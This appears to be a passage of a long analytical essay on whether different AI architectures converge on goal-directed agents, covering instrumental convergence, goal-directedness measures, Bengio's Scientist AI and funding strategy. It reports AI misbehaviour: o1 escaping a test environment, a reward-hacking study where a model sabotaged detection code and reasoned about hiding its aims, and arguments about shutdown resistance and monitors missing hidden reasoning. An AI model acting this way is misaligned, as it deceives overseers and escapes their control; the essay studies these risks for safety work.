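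To illustrate the economic part of the argument, suppose a job takes 1,000 steps, a program needs one second for each, and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one. The program can finish alone in about 17 minutes, but with approvals the job takes more than eight and a half hours. A company would find it hard to keep the approvals if its rivals had dropped them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, likewise attributes the industry's interest in agents to demand from users.

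The claim about intelligence is less certain. An agent can decide what to learn next, for example by running the experiment whose result it most needs. But training a very large model on fixed data has been an extremely efficient way to turn computing power into ability, so most of an agent's intelligence may come from a predictor inside it. Auto-GPT and other early language agents worked this way.

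Customers who want autonomy also don't necessarily want a machine with lasting aims. Trading firms let programs buy and sell without asking anyone, but they tightly restrict what the programs can do. In "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that people could get every useful ability from many bounded services like these. One service might translate documents and another design circuits, each with a fixed task and budget. Developing new services would be a service too, so AI could improve rapidly without any single agent trying to improve itself. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler writes that he assumes concerns about the danger from agents are important.

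Drexler shows that powerful AI could be a collection of separate services instead of one agent with one overall goal. His proposal is weaker as a forecast, because somebody has to combine the services. A customer who wanted a new drug would have to coordinate hundreds of them, and would pay well for a program to do it. That program would pursue a goal over months and choose its own means.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend that it be made an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan within their resources, those resources include the tool itself, which may be better than anyone else at carrying out the plan. The tool would have to search very widely for plans to make this recommendation, and a person would still have to accept it. Companies have readily handed work to language models, so the need for human acceptance offers little protection.

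### Rewarding results

Training on results favors networks that plan ahead, even though, as Brandes argued, training on existing text does not. When a reward depends on the outcome of a hundred steps, a network that predicts where each step leads will usually get more reward than one that responds only to its current situation. This argument applies only if developers reward long sequences of actions and the network is capable of planning.

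In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about what such an agent has to know. They consider a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see everything and each action leads to the next state with a fixed probability. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals. If its chance of success for every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, anyone who can watch its choices can work out those fixed probabilities without looking inside the agent.

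The method is to offer the agent choices between two incompatible goals. For example, to find out how often a sticky door opens when pushed, an experimenter could let the agent aim either for more than 50 openings in 100 pushes or for 50 or fewer. A competent agent will choose the likelier result. By changing the number until the agent switches, the experimenter can estimate the probability. If p is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

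√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points when n is 101, and about 0.75 points when n is 10,001. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore know its world more accurately. Richens and colleagues tested this in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

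This is good evidence that different routes lead to knowledge of the world. A game-trained agent with no explicit model of its world would still have to learn one implicitly if it became good at many long tasks. The exception is a myopic agent, whose goals depend only on the state immediately after its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect play by such an agent reveals nothing about how likely each outcome of an action is.

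But the theorem doesn't determine what an agent will want. The experimenter supplies every goal, and the agent pursues whichever one it receives. An agent that forgot each goal after finishing it would satisfy the theorem as well as one that secretly kept a goal of its own. The proof also doesn't show that the agent uses its knowledge to plan. The converse of the theorem doesn't hold either, since a system could predict the world accurately without pursuing any goal.

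### The same means for many goals

In "The basic AI drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-seeking AI would try to protect itself, gain resources and keep its goals from changing, unless its designers prevented it. Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. Even a machine that doesn't value survival for its own sake would have a reason to resist being switched off if that would stop it from achieving its goal.

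Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised the idea in "Optimal policies tend to seek power" (2021). Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we set its goal by ranking the four outcomes at random, being off ranks first a quarter of the time. If staying on offers 99 outcomes, being off ranks first one time in a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved that in worlds with suitable symmetries, keeping options open is similarly optimal for most reward functions.

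This calculation depends on goals chosen at random and an agent that always takes the best action, and training produces neither. Turner himself argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that reward shapes a network's habits but does not necessarily become its goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, was rewarded for getting the coin but learned to run right.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also assumed random goals and asked what follows from rational choice alone. In "Instrumental divergence" (2024), he found that rational agents would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their desires and prefer choices that keep more options open later. He found no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources. He concluded that the tendencies he did find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

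But an AI with one ordinary goal can cause trouble even if most possible goals are harmless. The symbolic assistant that had to finish a report by Friday had a good reason to stop the technician, and nobody had picked its goal at random. The convergence of means is therefore a serious danger once a system has a long-range goal and freedom to choose how to reach it, but it doesn't explain why the system would have such a goal.

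### Consistent choices

The last argument starts from inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. A trader can make three swaps with it and collect three pennies, leaving it with the fruit it started with. Theorems in decision theory show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a quantity called utility. According to the argument, if capable agents learn to avoid losses like these, they will all become utility maximisers.

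Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that we can predict almost nothing about behaviour from this. A robot that only twitches is perfectly maximising a utility function that gives a high value to exactly that sequence of twitches. Every possible pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing that a machine maximises utility doesn't let us predict whether it will take over a factory or lie on the floor. For that, we need to know that its utility depends on something simple in the outside world.

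In "There are no coherence theorems" (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step. An agent can avoid certain losses without being a maximiser, because its preferences may have gaps. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, and still can't if the Paris job pays £100 less. They might swap the better-paid Paris job for Rome, then Rome for the worse-paid Paris job, and end up £100 poorer. But they can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley has proposed using such gaps for safety, by training agents to have no preference between being switched off early and being switched off late.

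These replies refute the claim that intelligence alone makes an agent maximise, though developers may still train agents that do. The two better arguments, from customers and from training, are about what people choose to build, so convergence on goal-directed agents is likely under commercial pressure but not inevitable.

### How language models became agents

Language models provide a test, because they began as predictors and developers changed their training in stages.

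| Stage | What training rewarded | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction (GPT-3, 2020) | Guessing the next word of existing text | Broad knowledge, including how people plan |
| Human feedback (InstructGPT, 2022) | Answers that people rated highly | Following instructions |
| RL on checkable tasks (o1, 2024) | Correct final answers | Trying several strategies and dropping those that fail |
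| Long-running agents (2025–2026) | Completed work with software and other tools | Hours of work without a person approving each step |

A model trained only to predict text already had some capacity for agency, because people write a great deal about their plans. Programmers connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release. Companies, not the model itself, drove each later step toward agency, and they paid for it because it made the product more useful, as Gwern had predicted. Training models to get results also produced initiative that nobody had requested. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* gives the example of o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

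The agents have been more obedient than many pessimists expected. Liron Shapira, a software engineer who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, said in early 2026 that he had largely stopped reading his own code because it was quicker to ask an agent to change it. The agent worked for a while, then stopped and waited for his next instruction. Shapira had expected that even a request for coffee would lead a capable AI to seize whatever might help, and this experience made him somewhat less confident of that. But the attack on Hugging Face that summer showed that agents could go far outside their instructions to pursue a test score.

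### Measuring goal-directedness

To find out how far this change has gone, researchers need a measure. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed one based on prediction. They imagine a mouse with cheese on its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the hypothesis that it wants cheese but makes some mistakes predicts its choices better than a coin toss does. The score is the average improvement, measured with natural logarithms:

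0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour depends just as clearly on where the cheese is.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world with a cliff, a goal and gusts of wind. The score fell as they made an agent act more randomly. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it.

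The measure meets Shah's objection by requiring researchers to choose what the goal may be about. If they allow goals about the agent's own actions, any agent without randomness gets the highest possible score, including the twitching robot. For the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. A dangerous agent can also get a low score if nobody thought to include its goal. The measure also depends on the situations tested. In the original CoinRun levels, "it wants the coin" would have predicted the agent's moves very well.

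*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both a model's behaviour and what happens inside it. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model OpenAI released for anyone to run, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the map.

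When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text that keys mean progress in games. If so, the model got its main goal from the instruction and a weaker one from its training text.

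The team then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The map was blurred, but it usually placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if this map had been correct. That suggests many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these moves must fit the map by chance, since there are only four possible moves and one or two of them are right on any map.

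After the model had written out its reasoning, the map became harder to recover, but a probe could predict the next move 66% of the time, up from 42%. When the researchers made simple alterations to these activations, they had no reliable effect on the model's behaviour. The researchers had found information that matched a goal and a plan, but couldn't show that it caused the moves. The goal also lasted for only one maze, so the study couldn't show whether a model has aims that persist between tasks.

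### When cheating spread

An Anthropic study from November 2025, "Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL", investigated whether training a model for results could change its character more widely. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward. The researchers gave a pre-trained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with RL on real programming tasks they knew were open to such cheating. One trick was to stop the program early and report success, so the tests seemed to have passed.

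The model learned to cheat, as the researchers intended. At about the same point in training, it began to show more of other kinds of bad behaviour in tests, although nobody had rewarded them. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

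When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers think this is because the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways too. Rewarding cheating would therefore strengthen those other traits as well, unless the cheating was permitted and so didn't carry that association.

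The experiment was artificial because the team had taught the tricks and chosen tasks that allowed them. It still shows that a wrong reward can cause faults beyond the one it directly rewards. A game-trained agent that learned to exploit its score would have had no concept of a cheater to imitate, so its fault might have stayed narrower. But the researchers couldn't have fixed it by explaining that cheating was allowed.

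### Byrnes's case for ruthless AI

Steven Byrnes, who expects a sudden takeoff from brain-like AI, thinks the good behaviour of today's models is no guide to how later systems will behave. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he notes that an AI able to found companies or sciences would have to find sequences of actions that work, which are extremely rare. He thinks only two methods can do this in practice: imitating people who already know what to do, or searching for whatever actions bring about a desired result.

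A model trained to imitate people usually picks up their ordinary restraint, because most people aren't ruthless, but a system that searches for whatever gets results has no such restraint unless someone builds it in. If its goal is to make the user happy, it may find that drugging the user works best. If it loses reward when people catch it lying, it learns to avoid getting caught. Byrnes recalls that people who worked with RL agents in the 2010s saw this kind of behavior all the time.

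He believes language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, with a small amount of result-seeking added. In his interview with Liron Shapira, he pointed out that RL on checkable tasks provides far less information than text prediction. He also cited a paper that found models rarely solve a problem after such training if they couldn't solve it in a thousand attempts before it. Picking one attempt out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Finding the answer from a network with random parameters would take hundreds or thousands of bits.

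Byrnes then imagines millions of language models sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years. Humans invented writing, science and industry without outside training data. To do the same, the models would have to keep changing their own parameters to absorb new ideas, and something would have to select which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes expects errors to accumulate until the models became useless. If they kept whatever worked, what they learned by searching for results would gradually replace what they had learned from people. If each round of learning replaced a tenth of what remained from people, about 35% of the original would be left after 10 rounds and less than 0.003% after 100.

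Byrnes doubts that language models can learn in this open-ended way, and expects a different kind of AI to do it. He predicts that either kind would be ruthless if it learned this way, unless somebody first invents a way to prevent that. He told Shapira, somewhat reluctantly, that he would put the chance of disaster at 90%.

### What his critics dispute

The thin layer may matter more than Byrnes suggests. Ten bits are enough to turn something a model does once in a thousand attempts into its usual behaviour. If a model very occasionally tries to break out of a test, a reward that mistakenly favours this could make it try every time. Developers have also increased the share of RL in training, and Byrnes acknowledges that he doesn't know the laboratories' unpublished methods. The Anthropic study supports both sides. A limited amount of RL had wide effects, but what the model had learned from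 human text determined them.

One commenter on Byrnes's post thought it more likely than not that character training, which rewards a model for acting like a decent and honest person, would keep human-level systems from becoming ruthless. Developers could continue this training for as long as the model kept learning. If character training made up a tenth of each of the 100 rounds in the example, its share would stay at a tenth instead of shrinking towards zero. The model could also judge new ideas by its existing values, much as people notice when a successful project no longer serves its original purpose. The commenter was less confident that this would work for superintelligence.

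Others doubted that imitating and seeking results are the only possibilities. People revise their beliefs whenever something surprises them, without copying anyone or pursuing a reward. Humans are also the best counterexample to the claim that result-seeking minds must be ruthless, because Byrnes himself thinks the brain works by reinforcement learning and planning. He replies that evolution gave people social instincts, and he is trying to work out how those instincts work so that engineers can build something similar.

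The disagreement is therefore about whether existing methods already provide a good enough substitute. Leike reported that models had improved by late 2025, which suggests that character training can withstand the amount of RL developers were using then. Nobody has tested it on a system that rewrites most of its own knowledge over a long period, the case that worries Byrnes.

### What would still differ between routes

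Even if all routes end in agents, the agents could have very different goals. It also matters when the systems become agents, because that determines what they know at that point and how much experience people have had with weaker versions.

| Route | Source of goals | When agency appears | Knowledge of human values by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Human writing, then ratings and task rewards | In stages, after broad learning | Extensive |
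| Game-trained agents | The score, and whatever coincides with it in training | At the start of training | Almost none |
| Logical planners | A written goal, and sub-goals the program derives | When someone connects a planner to the means to act | Whatever people have written into it |
| Emulated people | Human instincts and one person's life | As soon as the emulation works | As much as the original person had |

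It isn't always better for agents to arrive late. *llms as a planning overhang* warns that tools which can already forecast and plan would make the first ambitious agents much more capable. It considers speeding up research on agents and slowing work on such tools, so that agents arrive while there is less for them to exploit. This would give people practice with weak agents, but it could also produce agents that understood very little about human values. Companies partly avoided this choice with language models, because they began using them as agents while the models were still unreliable and then improved their knowledge and agency together.

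Game-trained agents would have given researchers far more early practice at measuring goals. They could have used MacDermott and colleagues' method, which requires running many different agents in the same environment. But those measurements would have covered only goals inside the game. An agent that learned to protect its score before it learned about people might have treated a person trying to correct it as another obstacle.

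A logical planner would have had the most clearly stated goal and fitted Omohundro's argument best, since planners find the means to an end. People could have limited the danger by asking for one plan at a time, then deleting the goal and every sub-goal derived from it. That protection would have weakened once customers wanted a planner that ran continuously and responded to events without waiting for anyone.

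An emulated person would have been an agent from the start. But people have many competing aims and often can't rank them, as with the jobs in Paris and Rome. Most would sooner see a project fail than kill to complete it. Emulated people would also have a reason to resist being switched off that doesn't depend on any task, because most people want to live. Changing what they care about could wrong them, as in Bradley and Saad's story of Emma.

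## What do these comparisons say about which architectures to favour now?

People's decisions about what to build partly determine whether advanced AI becomes an agent and where its goals come from, so funders and governments can try to influence both. Nick Bostrom calls the general strategy differential technological development, which means speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that they arrive in a better order. If someone is going to learn how to make a deadly virus in 2030, a vaccine finished in 2028 is worth far more than one finished in 2032.

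The strategy is hard to apply to AI because safer and more dangerous designs often share most of their parts. The neuron models that brain emulation needs, for example, would also help people build brain-like AI.

### Four questions for any architecture

Before backing an architecture on safety grounds, a funder should ask whether it is safer than the present one at equal capability, and whether it can do the same work at a price customers will pay. The funder should also ask whether support would change which route leads, since money is wasted on a design that would win anyway or has no chance. Finally, the funder should ask how much the work would help advance worse routes.

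A simple calculation can combine the answers. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if language models lead to AGI, 8% if a safer design does, and 50% if a more dangerous design does. Without support, the safer design has a 5% chance of leading to AGI. Support raises that to 15%, but the published research also raises the dangerous design's chance from zero to 2%.

| Which design leads | Risk if it leads | Chance without support | Chance with support | Chance with support and more spillover |
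|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 20% | 95% | 83% | 80% |
| Safer design | 8% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| More dangerous design | 50% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Total risk | | 19.4% | 18.8% | 19.7% |

Support is worthwhile in the fourth column, where it lowers the total risk by 0.6 percentage points. The last column differs only in the chance that spillover puts the dangerous design in the lead, which is 5% instead of 2%. Support then raises the total risk, even though the safer design is as safe as before and just as likely to succeed. With these figures, support breaks even when the chance of that spillover is 4%.

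The example leaves out time, which Nate Soares thinks is the scarcest resource. He objects to researchers who justify work on AI's abilities by saying that it helps safety even more. Researchers can do some safety work in parallel, but they have to do other parts in sequence because each idea builds on the last. If the sequential part takes 25 years and AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings AGI forward by two years leaves too little time to finish that part, even if the project completes 900 years' worth of the parallel work.

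### How Scientist AI is meant to avoid goals

The most developed proposal for a safer architecture comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who helped to invent modern deep learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system is meant to help scientists, to check the actions of other AI systems, and eventually to help people build superintelligence more safely. In June 2025, Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

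*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design more formally. The predictor takes a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability that y is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability one should assign after starting with a broad set of possible theories and weighting each by how well it explains the data.

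To keep the system from absorbing human goals along with human text, its builders would label the data before training. They would record most text as something somebody said, with the source and date, and reserve plain statements of fact for direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations. The sentence "this supplement cures colds" would become "this website claimed that the supplement cures colds". The predictor then has to model why the website made the claim, and the possible explanations always include that the claim is true.

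Suppose the supplement has a 5% chance of working before anyone looks at the evidence. The website would make its claim 90% of the time if the supplement worked and, because the owner sells it, 60% of the time if it did not, so the claim raises the probability only to about 7%. A successful independent trial would then raise it to about 56%, assuming a trial would succeed 80% of the time if the supplement worked and 5% of the time if it did not. A pure language model asked to continue the website's text would praise the supplement.

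The other main safeguard, consequence invariance, means that training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause. Suppose a bank has an even chance of failing, but a published forecast of failure would frighten its customers into withdrawing their money. Suppose also that training scored forecasts against what happened after publication, with a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% would receive a penalty of 0.69, while a forecast of 99% that caused the bank to fail would receive only 0.01, so the system would learn to make its own predictions come true. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of data, and its builders could not choose between versions according to how well each had done in the world.

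When someone uses the system, ordinary program code passes their questions to the predictor. The code also uses the predictor to estimate how likely each answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if it would raise the risk too much compared with giving no answer. For hard questions, a second network proposes intermediate statements, which people can read as an explanation, and the predictor assigns a probability to each.

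### What the safety argument assumes

Bengio and colleagues accept that training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They prove that, under certain conditions, the chance of this is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training loss, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because a serious, deliberate harm would require many mistaken safety judgements that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern.

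For example, suppose a harmful plan needs the predictor to approve 20 dangerous steps, and one in ten predictors of a given accuracy wrongly approves any particular step. If the mistakes are independent, one predictor in 10²⁰ makes them all. Even if training made such predictors a billion times more common, the chance of getting one would be only one in 10¹¹.

But neural networks generalise, so their mistakes often come in groups. A single false belief, for example that a certain supplier is always trustworthy, could produce all 20 errors. If one predictor in a thousand held that belief, R would be 0.001, and the bound would guarantee nothing unless C was also known to be small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for expecting small values but have not measured them on a working system or worked out how to label the data.

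Another difficulty is that a network may contain information that its statements leave out. The intermediate statements help because they contribute to the prediction and training penalises inconsistent ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a partial answer. Some of the information might never appear in words, and a hidden goal-seeking process could in principle give sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such a process would have to sustain many linked errors, a pattern they expect to be rare.

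LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its argument covers only the danger that the predictor develops goals of its own, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. These exclusions matter in practice because a predictor with no goals could still help a terrorist, or underestimate a danger that its data didn't reveal.

### Can a predictor do science?

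*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, raises two objections to the 2025 version. The first is that someone who asks how to cure cancer might receive a plan that includes building an agent to do it. The second is that a system that can't act will struggle to learn what causes what. For example, hospital records might show that patients who take a drug die more often, either because the drug is harmful or because doctors give it to the sickest patients. An experiment can settle the question by giving the drug to patients chosen at random.

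A commenter replied that causes usually come before their effects, and that people are usually right when they describe causes, so an AI can learn a lot without experimenting. Bengio's proposal also lets the system suggest experiments for people to carry out. This answers the objection in principle, but waiting for people would be slow. If an agent could run and learn from 100 simulated experiments a day while a human team approved five, the agent would finish in a month what would take the team twenty months. The disadvantage would be smaller in medicine, where a trial takes years whoever designs it.

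Another critic pointed out that the 2025 version could make predictions about an imaginary world in which the AI had no influence. That removes the incentive to steer events, but makes the predictions less useful to people who plan to act on them. The 2026 version handles this better because it can predict what would follow from releasing an answer, as long as training never rewards it for the result. If several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the surrounding code chooses among them by rules that people can inspect.

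### Can Scientist AI compete?

Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment methods against seven general ways such methods might fail. They thought Scientist AI would avoid several of the failures that affect today's methods, including AI that pretends to be aligned during training. Its main weakness was the "safety tax", the lost performance or extra cost that developers must accept for safety. They expected it to be much less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong reason not to use it. They also warned that agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system.

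Bengio is more optimistic. He told Wiblin in April 2026 that training a system to work out what is true might make it more capable as well as more honest. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the idea if it were promising. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods. Both explanations are plausible, but only a working system similar in size to the companies' current models can show who is right.

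Bengio now plans to meet the demand for agents by building one from the predictor. A program would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, then choose the best one. He believes he can extend the guarantees to such an agent, though the paper published that July does not include that extension.

This extension brings back part of the danger that the predictor was meant to avoid. Suppose the program considers a million plans, of which 1% would cause serious harm, and the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. On average, one harmful plan gets through. If that plan achieves the user's goal better than the safe plans do, perhaps because it violates a constraint they meet, the program will choose it. An honest predictor with a very low error rate can therefore still lead to a harmful choice if the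 program searches through enough plans.

Using the predictor to monitor other companies' agents is a more modest aim, and probably the best reason to support it now. Dung and Mai explain the benefit with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same circumstances. A monitor trained differently from the agents it watches could catch problems that another language model would miss.

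Even this would be expensive. Bengio has said the monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it watches, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero could save money by adapting an existing language model, and Bengio and colleagues think such experiments would provide useful evidence. But the predictor in their safety argument does not start from a language model, and one that did might inherit the faults of the systems it was supposed to check.

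Scientist AI also has a spillover problem, because an accurate model of the world is useful to anyone who wants to build an agent, and the program that turns its predictions into actions could be fairly simple. Bengio acknowledges that someone could remove the safety checks. The predictor does well on the safety question, but support for it would be easier to justify if LawZero kept the most capable versions secure.

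### Keeping the reasoning in words

Developers also face a smaller architectural choice, between models that reason in readable text and models that reason in hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between a network's layers. Hidden reasoning is attractive because a hidden state can hold far more information than a word. If a model chooses among 100,000 word fragments, each one carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 10,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, has room for 160,000 bits. A model could not use all of that space effectively, but it would no longer have to reduce each intermediate result to a word.

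Developers can allow more hidden reasoning without abandoning text, as in the looped design that Fortune attributed to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A 100-layer network that runs through its layers four times before writing each fragment can carry out about 400 successive steps instead of 100. Every Transformer does some hidden reasoning, so banning it outright would make little sense. A workable standard would have to limit how much a model can do between readable steps, or require developers to show that monitors can still catch serious misbehaviour.

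Readable reasoning does well on most of the four questions. If two systems are equally capable, the one with readable reasoning gives people an extra way to notice a dangerous plan, though the text may be incomplete. Supporting it could also make a difference, because the few companies that train the leading models could agree on a standard. Better methods for monitoring text would do little to help anyone build a more dangerous architecture.

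Competition could undermine an agreement to avoid hidden reasoning. If hidden reasoning made a model 5% cheaper to run, companies might give it up in return for better monitoring. They would be much less willing if it halved the cost or let a rival solve problems that their own models could not. The case for an agreement is therefore strongest before any company depends on the more efficient design.

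### The laboratories that want to replace language models

Investors are putting far more money into alternatives designed mainly to be more capable. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) to build technology that handles the physical world better than products like ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March, when it was less than three months old. That is about 29 times what LawZero had raised from donors by April.

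LeCun's approach centres on a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change. For example, it might predict that a glass will fall if a robot pulls the tablecloth. Scientist AI also contains a world model, and whether such a model is dangerous depends on what its builders add. If a planner tries out actions in the model and picks whichever best achieves an objective, the result is an agent. The agent's plans may be easier to inspect than a language model's, because people can check the predicted result of each action. But the agent would need a well-chosen objective and a good understanding of what people object to, and video of physical events would teach it little about consent or fairness.

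David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further by planning to use reinforcement learning without human data. The safety case for supporting this work is weak. Even if its systems were no more capable than others, they would have learned to pursue reward before they learned about human values, like game-trained agents. If the method worked, it might also compete very well. A safety-minded funder could usefully pay for outsiders to test such systems, but has no clear reason to help build them.

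### The disagreement over steering

People who agree that architecture matters still give conflicting advice. Paul Christiano regards agents built from language models as unusually safe at any given level of ability, and favours sharing information about what they can and cannot do. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he guesses that the benefits of sharing, which helps governments and companies prepare, are five to ten times the harm from faster AI progress. He also thinks the world might have been safer if somebody had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, because the next step would then have been very expensive and fewer chips would have been available to run large numbers of AI systems.

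His evidence also suggests that support for this route would have made little difference. He notes that several people independently got GPT-3 to write out its reasoning within two months of its release. If an idea is that easy to find, paying someone to find it sooner hardly changes which route leads. This supports his advice against trying to improve safety by speeding up work on agents.

Nadav Brandes proposes that developers avoid using open-ended RL to give models new abilities. His proposal has almost no spillover, since deciding not to train something gives nobody a new tool. But a company that did this alone would probably lose customers to its competitors. Christiano comes close to Brandes's position in one case. He thought that if existing models could already transform the economy with better software around them, the most important thing would be to notice this and slow down progress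 beyond GPT-4.

Soares doubts that the present route can be made safe in time. He would rather set hard legal limits on how capable language models may become and start work on alternatives now. He expects the alternatives to compete with what people could do on home computers, but not to match large-scale training. The limits would therefore deal with the competition problem and give researchers time to try a slower method, possibly including brain emulation.

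That plan is much less likely to work if Steven Byrnes is right that someone could train a brain-like superintelligence on a handful of chips. The limits would then stop the large companies but leave tens of thousands of smaller groups free to continue. An alternative that was only good enough to compete with home computers would have to compete with superintelligence. Soares's plan is much more promising if dangerous AI continues to need enormous data centres that inspectors can find.

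In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes also warns that campaigns against language models can help researchers who want to replace these models with something more powerful, because the researchers can present themselves as allies of the campaigners. Many already describe their work with words that suggest safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken. Governments would find it very hard to regulate them, because they mainly test small models and publish papers and code.

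Opponents of dangerous AI can heed his warning without defending language models, by objecting to particular abilities, such as breaking into computers or improving AI without supervision, whatever the system's architecture. A rule based on abilities would still apply if a brain-like system replaced current models, while a rule written for large language models might not. Small secret projects would still be hard to find, though, and Byrnes expects even well-designed public campaigns to delay AGI only slightly.

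### Why a prototype looks safe

All this advice relies on comparing language models, whose faults millions of people have seen, with designs that exist only as prototypes or on paper. The comparison favours these designs because they have not yet been given access to a bank account, trained under commercial pressure or attacked by thousands of people trying to misuse them. Proponents of a new architecture also tend to describe the version they hope to build, while critics of language models describe the version companies sell.

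Several routes lost some of their apparent safety when people made them more useful. Language models did when developers began to rely heavily on RL, and EURISKO did when it began to write its own rules. Scientist AI began as a system that would not act, and Bengio is now designing an agent based on it. These examples suggest that anyone estimating the safety of a prototype should allow for the changes its builders will make to sell it, though they don't prove that the differences between routes disappear.

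In the earlier numerical example, the safer design had an 8% risk of catastrophe, 12 points below the risk from language models. If commercial development removed half that advantage, its risk would be 14%. Support would then lower the total risk by 0.6 points through the safer design and raise it by 0.6 points through spillover, leaving no net benefit. Whether a prototype seems worth backing can therefore depend on modest optimism about it.

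Funders can reduce this uncertainty by paying for comparisons before they pay for a full-scale system. LawZero could adapt two copies of a language model, one with its own method and one by ordinary means, and test whether the first is more honest at equal ability. Independent testers could then try to make both approve harmful plans. Funders would pay for a larger experiment only if the results were good, which would save most of the money if they were bad. The test would still miss problems that appear only at much greater ability, so success would be a reason to continue carefully.

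### Who has acted on this reasoning

LawZero is the clearest case of donors backing an architecture because they think it may be safer. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes its launch as an attempt to avoid the dangers of agents by taking a fundamentally different approach from the large companies. LawZero started with $30 million from backers including the Future of Life Institute, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation in August, and LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA in July. NVIDIA also invested in LeCun's company, so its support for LawZero doesn't show that it prefers the safer route.

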